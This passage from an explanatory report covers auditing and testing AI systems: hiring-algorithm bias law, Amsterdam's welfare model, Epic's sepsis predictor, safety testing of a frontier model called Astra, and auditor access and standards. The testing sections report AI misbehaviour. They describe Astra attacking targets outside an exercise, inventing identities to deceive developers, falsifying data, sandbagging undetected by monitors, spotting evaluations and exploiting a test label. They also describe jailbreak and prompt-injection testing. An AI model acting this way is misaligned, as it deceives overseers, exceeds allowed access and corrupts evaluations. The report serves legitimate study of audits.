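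Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected an earlier bias and has since moved some models towards neutrality. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model. They also used one prompt and made the models answer without reasoning first. A commercial hiring product would add its own instructions and cut-offs, so an employer could not treat these results as an audit of the product it was buying. A model can also appear neutral because it is bad at assessing candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* calls this an "illusion of neutrality", and it is a good reason to check that a program can tell strong candidates from weak ones.

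A program can pass a paired test and still have an adverse impact. If it marks down career breaks, it will treat "Emily" and "Greg" the same when both have one, but more of the real applicants with career breaks may be women. So the tester also has to look for proxies. Checking each attribute separately may miss a combination that reveals someone's sex, so the tester can train a second model to predict sex from all the attributes together. If its predictions are accurate, the tester can remove suspect attributes, rerun the original program, and check how its impact ratio and accuracy change.

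### Trying alternatives

Suppose the chain tests a version of the program that ignores career breaks. The impact ratio for women rises from 0.70 to 0.83, but the program correctly predicts who stays for a year in 74 of 100 cases instead of 75. The chain then has to decide whether to switch to this version.

Under Title VII, a person who sues must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Under the Guidelines, the employer should look for alternatives itself as part of a validity study, which gathers evidence that a test predicts or reflects job performance. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one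 with less adverse impact, so the chain should probably switch.

The US government no longer accepts that standard. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example was New Haven, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

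The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow a claim based on a better alternative, but the person suing would have to prove that the alternative was equally effective, including on cost. Any debatable difference would count in the employer's favour, so the chain could keep its original program because it made one more correct prediction in 100. The opinion also treats neutral-looking actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, a developer takes a legal risk by choosing a model because it narrows a racial gap. Unlike in New Haven, however, before deployment no applicant has yet earned a result that the employer could take away.

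The Office of Personnel Management has since removed the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules. As of July 2026, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines through a final rule to be issued in November 2026 and effective in January 2027. Title VII would remain, as the National Law Review points out, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. An employer that stops testing would be less able to defend itself against their claims.

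Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software, searched for alternative models as part of its development process. Its applicants played games based on neuroscience research. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a model trained on the game results of top performers in a role then scored each applicant's fit for that role. Before deploying a model, pymetrics calculated its "minimum bias ratio", the impact ratio of the worst-off group. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, the company retrained it until a version passed.

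A team from Northeastern University audited this process in summer 2020. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the auditors' own summary, the main question was whether pymetrics' source code applied the four-fifths rule as its documentation described. The company supplied the information the team requested. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the code did apply the rule. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as accountability done well, partly because the company had a chance to update its system before facing any sanction.

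The audit answered a narrow question, however, because a company could apply the four-fifths rule correctly to games that predicted nothing about the job. Repeated retraining also creates a statistical problem that checking the code may not reveal. A model with a true impact ratio of 0.75 would score 0.80 or better in about two out of five tests on samples of 200 men and 100 women. A company that keeps testing new versions on samples that small will eventually find one that passes by luck, so it should check the chosen model on fresh data. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring software and concluded that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

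### Testing again in live use: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam thoroughly tested Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications to investigate, but its results in live use differed from those in testing. According to the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city wanted to avoid repeating the harm that biased algorithms had done to innocent people in earlier Dutch searches for benefit fraud. It wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a real problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists three assessments, including one on data protection.

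The fullest account of the testing is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and documentation through a public records request. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust those figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

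Smart Check used 15 attributes of each applicant, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background. City staff trained it on past investigations, in which more than half of the cases had the label "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

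| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. These percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. Because these base rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a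 Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants.

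From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely improved. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

Guo and Geiger (2025), in the MIT Technology Review article *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, describe two views of the city's Smart Check project. Paul de Koning, who worked on it, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it threatened welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot's failure does not settle that dispute, because de Zwart's objection could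 still apply to a model that met the city's targets.

Lighthouse could explain only part of the failure. The threshold for flagging people was probably too low, since the training data contained a far larger share of suspicious cases than real life did. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The people applying in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. The city also lost its basis for comparison, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If the city had sent a random half of the applications through the old process, it could have checked whether caseworkers were making the same mistakes that summer.

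## How is a system tested for safety before it is released?

Amsterdam's testers mainly compared how Smart Check's mistakes affected different groups. Safety testers want to know how often a system goes wrong overall and how much harm it could do. This is easier with a narrow system, one that does a single job, because testers can compare its answers with what happened. Even then, the result depends heavily on whose data they use, as hospitals discovered with the sepsis predictor that OSTP cited in the Blueprint.

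### A narrow system: Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which released its sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to a patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. Epic had reported an AUC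 of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63 at Michigan.

Michigan's hospitals had set the alert threshold at a score of 6, within the range that Epic suggested. The published figures imply these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Its alerts might have helped only the 183 correctly flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

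According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said that Michigan's threshold was relatively low and that a higher one would produce fewer false alerts. It would, but it would also miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

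Epic's definition of sepsis better explains the gap. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

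A later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan supports this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model therefore did little better than chance in the period when an early warning is most useful.

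Epic did not need to falsify anything to get its higher figures, and Singh said its analysis was not wrong by its own definitions. When a developer tests a model on its own data, the test tends to have the same faults as the model. If the labels are wrong in the training data, they are probably wrong in the test data too, and the model scores well for reproducing the error. The developer's patients may also differ from those elsewhere. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

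Epic released a rebuilt version in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis (company statement in Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its figures held up well. But hospitals had been using the new model for more than three years before this study appeared.

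The new version still needs testing in each hospital. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. All four health systems had first tuned the model to their own past patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

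A hospital can do much of this testing before it relies on a model. It can run the model and record the scores without showing them to staff, then later compare the scores with the diagnoses.

### A frontier model, step by step

Testers of a frontier model start from a harm and work backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause it. They cannot simply compare the model's answers with a list of diagnoses, because it has no single job. OpenAI published a detailed example of such testing, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, on 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra. A system card is a developer's own account of how it tested a model.

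OpenAI tracks severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates its own development. Its cyberattack scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of industrial control systems. In some scenarios a criminal uses the model, but in others the model attacks a system without anyone asking it to. Refusing harmful requests can't prevent those unprompted attacks, so OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own actions.

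OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction.

OpenAI supports these descriptions with numbers where it can. In one biology test, the model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also gave it to 12 scientists with doctorates and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%. For newer tests of advanced biological design, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and acknowledged that setting a threshold was difficult.

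Testers cannot let a model attack a power station, so they use tasks that need similar skills. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built another version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

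OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and watched it work without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had produced a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

Outside testing by Irregular, a security company, produced a more modest result. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It would have been hard to conclude from that evidence alone that Astra had reached the Critical level. A developer can sometimes run a more demanding test than an outsider, especially if the developer gives the model more time and computing power.

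Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a low score means little if the model could have done better with other instructions or tools. They vary the prompts, add software that lets the model use tools, and sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

A model can look less capable than it is if it refuses to answer test questions. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. This is a cautious upper estimate, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong if it had answered them fully. OpenAI generally treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also found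 that Astra could underperform on a test when told to, without OpenAI's monitors detecting it.

Red-teamers attack a system's protections as a hostile user would. Many try jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI tested Astra with automated attackers that changed their approach in response to its answers, and gave it credit only if it resisted every attempt.

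Gray Swan, an outside company, tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could make Astra steal data or carry out unauthorised transactions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Red-teamers need to report the number of attempts because a determined attacker will try more than once.

OpenAI classed its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for self-improvement. It still released Astra, after adding safeguards that included a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can intervene. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access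 first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Developers can also restrict the more dangerous abilities to certain customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes a model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on the one for general use.

In this process the developer chooses the harms, thresholds and tests, and then decides whether it has passed.

### When an outsider's test finds what the developer's did not

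OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both tested whether Astra would attack forbidden targets when it was stuck on a difficult cybersecurity problem. In OpenAI's version, the testers planted an easier way to get the answer in the equipment around the test, which Astra was not allowed to access. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs.

The Institute simulated a challenge in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious action outside the exercise, sometimes inventing identities to deceive the developers of a simulated open-source project and get harmful code accepted. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, Astra took malicious action outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

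OpenAI summarised these results in its own system card. They do not show that Astra would attack real projects. The Institute noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that it was unclear how much this affected its actions. But OpenAI's test alone would have been too reassuring. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

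### How much does a clean result prove?

Even without such differences between tests, a run with no failures proves less than it seems to. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent tests and the system passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. By convention, the testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution to:

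(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 0.003, or about 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses of the system would produce 30,000 failures. In general, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
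| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true rate could be much lower than the limit, or even zero, and the testers would need more tests to find out. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator of Astra, ran a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that Astra falsified data in 17 runs. If that is the true rate, a team that ran the task only 1,000 times would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no falsification.

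The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A team that rewords 20 scenarios 50 times each has 1,000 tests, but if the wording makes little difference, it learns little more than it would from 20. No failures in 20 tests is compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

Testing also relies on the more doubtful assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, with Astra taking the next step in each. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, or 0.063%, about half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, ten million similar tasks would produce about 6,300 flags. OpenAI warned that its staff's work differs from its customers', so the figure is better for comparing the two models than for predicting harm to the public.

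Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In Apollo's evaluation, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. Apollo had only three days to test the model. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (how far the model's aims match what its developers intend).

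Test results may also depend on who the model thinks is testing it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in *User awareness in frontier models* that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. They gave two of Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities and members of the general public. With the well-known AI figures, the models were on average slightly less confident about their own behaviour and abilities, graded answers a little more harshly and reasoned more often.

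The average effects were small, at 1.4 percentage points for confidence about behaviour, but they were larger for some individuals, particularly AI safety researchers. Zhong and colleagues then compared one prominent researcher with ordinary users across 24 models from several companies. Reported confidence was lower with the researcher in 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

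They found no obvious harm in these shifts. Still, professional AI testers are among the people most likely to get unrepresentative answers if they use their own names. Testers can avoid that problem by using invented names, but they may then miss how a model treats people it recognises. Newer models' reasoning also tends to include less about the user's identity, which makes the effect harder to detect. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

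### What testing before release misses

Real users do things that testers do not expect. Earlier tests of whether chatbots admit to being AI mostly used direct questions such as "Are you an AI?" But when the UK's AI Security Institute asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% chose to ask directly. When the Institute tried the participants' questions on 23 text and speech models, the wording and context affected the answers more than the choice of model did.

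A developer can also connect a tested model to new tools. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated Astra's system card with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously can encounter situations that never arise in a short conversation, so the developer needs to test the whole product again.

Later updates create a similar problem, because a buyer who relies on an old system card may be reading about a different version of the model. OpenAI says its scores for earlier models may come from newer versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. Reported results can also change when the model does not, as on 22 September, when OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test wrongly.

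Some risks arise before public release, while the developer's own staff are using the model. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after a 2026 hacking incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been working on difficult problems from a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI now requires new models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then restricts their use for an initial period. Outsiders have also begun to examine internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

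Finally, a test can no longer measure improvement once a model gets nearly everything right. OpenAI has retired two cybersecurity tests for this reason and is considering retiring two of its four main tests of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Replacing a test takes time, and the replacement may also have faults. One biology test that OpenAI used for a while required models to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without telling them that each set of five contained only one. Some versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

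## What must an auditor see, and which standards govern the work?

An auditor can miss a serious fault if the developer does not let them look in the right place or give them enough time. The team that audited pymetrics had the company's source code, while Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. Auditors also need criteria, which they increasingly take from published standards.

### Four kinds of access

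*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send the system inputs and study its outputs, much as a user can. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff.

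| Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Failures, and how often they occur on the auditor's inputs | Whether other inputs cause failures; what causes them |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | How likely a rare output is, without waiting for it to appear | Most causes inside the model |
| Full model (white-box) | Failures that only stronger attacks expose; abilities that safety training has hidden | What the training data contained; why the developer made its choices |
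| Documents, data and staff (outside-the-box) | Faults in the data; whether the developer followed its own procedures | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also query it |

An auditor with suitable applications can calculate the hiring program's impact ratio from queries alone. One harmful answer is enough to prove that a language model has a fault, but queries cannot prove that it has none, because it accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor cannot test a product's filters separately from the model behind them. The product may therefore look safe even though the model would be dangerous if someone got around the filters. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often do not match how it reached its answer.

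Grey-box access helps auditors assess rare outputs. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access to the model's word probabilities, an auditor who knows which answer to look for can calculate how likely it is by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

An auditor with white-box access to the full model can calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to failing, instead of guessing, and can fine-tune it to restore abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. White-box access matters less for attacks that transfer between models. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude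 2 using an openly available model, and a black-box auditor can reuse such attacks.

Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot is limited to collecting conversations and looking for pandering in them. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a second program to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If that program fails, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, but not proof, because a better program might succeed.

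Some faults are visible only in material around the model, such as training data and internal records. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. In the hiring example, an auditor might learn from internal records that the developer had tested and rejected a version with a better impact ratio, which querying the finished program would not reveal.

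Outside researchers usually get only black-box access, while a developer's own staff may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Models with published weights, such as Llama 4, are an exception, though their developers can still keep the training data secret.

### How much access is enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. It argues that a system's outputs are conclusive evidence of what the system does, while other evidence is less conclusive. Auditors can also reuse tests on different companies' products, or after a developer changes its training methods, without exposing trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, but they think auditors often do not need access to the entire training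 process.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest, since neither paper says that queries are enough for every audit. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a statistical test to decide how much more access to give. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the hiring program is lawful, chooses an acceptable risk of a wrong verdict, and then works out what evidence the test needs.

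The choice of presumption matters most when the auditor has little access. A developer that reveals little will probably pass if the auditor presumes that its program is lawful, but it has a reason to open its records if it must show that the program is lawful. Brundage and colleagues recommend placing part of this burden on the developer: an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent.

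Auditors also need time. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Yet Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). With so little time, evaluators mostly have to use existing tests and can't repeat the ones that go wrong. A longer period has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release.

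Charnock and colleagues recommend giving auditors more access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with comprehensive information would suit a release that depends on the evaluators' findings. They classify some fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues associate it with white-box access. Because these labels are ambiguous, an audit report should list what the auditor was able to do.

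### Security objections and remedies

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and evaluators who work for several developers may inadvertently carry know-how between them. Deeper audits also take up more of the developer's staff time.

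Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without a copy of the weights. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors send it commands through a restricted interface. In principle, the auditors could do everything that white-box access allows except copy the weights. They could also write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. Such interfaces are hard to design, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from information that looks harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

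Another remedy is on-site review, in which auditors work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Developers can add confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of every file an auditor opens. They can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may spread more know-how than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

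The newer technical remedies for leaks are less mature. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a way of protecting both the model and the evaluators' tests. The tests need protection because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model to pass them. As of January 2026, OpenMined had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use. But on-site review needs no new technology, so the risk of leaks is a weak reason to refuse deep access altogether.

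### An internal audit in five stages

A developer's own auditors face fewer of these obstacles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people who worked at Google, sets out a procedure for them in which a dedicated team checks a product against the company's declared principles before launch. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

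1. Scoping: the auditors establish the product's purpose and the principles that apply. They write a social impact assessment, and a review board that includes outside experts and people from marginalised groups considers the ethics. The auditors barely touch the system at this stage.
2. Mapping: they record who is responsible for what and interview the engineers. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists how a product could fail and what would follow. A false alarm from the abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.
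3. Artifact collection: they check that the engineers have produced the required documents. These include a datasheet describing the training data and a model card describing the model's performance and intended uses. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger.
4. Testing: they try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. They find that the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups.
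5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan with the engineers. The consultancy could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and ask customers to opt in. It might cancel the abuse tool.

The auditors keep the documents in a "design history file", an idea from medical device regulation, and summarise them in a report. An outside auditor could later use the file to reconstruct the main decisions.

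This procedure relies heavily on the company's goodwill. The company chooses the principles, and Raji and colleagues don't specify how large a gap between groups it should tolerate. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and could end up just managing its reputation. Both clients are invented, so the examples illustrate the procedure but don't show whether real executives would cancel a profitable product on their auditors' advice.

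### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their framework for outside auditors of frontier developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | The system has no glaring problems | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
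| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems; safety and incident records; interviews across the company | The company tested its models as it described, and the model under audit is the one in use | Problems outside the auditor's samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | The company's claims are very likely true, and it has no large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
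| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't test. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations and compare its written policies with what staff say happens. These checks should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud.

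An AAL-3 auditor would track the company's use of computing power to detect hidden training runs, and someone other than the company would pay for the audit. AAL-4 is meant for audits between parties that don't trust each other, such as a check on whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if investment in the necessary tools began soon. They called their cost estimates very uncertain.

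The levels are based on reasoning and on precedents from fields such as finance and arms control, not on trials in which auditors with different access searched for the same planted faults. "High assurance" therefore does not correspond to a measured success rate.

### Standards for companies, certifiers and products

Standards give auditors criteria that the company did not write. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for organisations under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify companies against it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

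Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The company must assess risks, carry out internal audits and correct problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

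The European standards for the AI Act have more legal force. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each standard reflects the Act before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, following the standard brings a "presumption of conformity", according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

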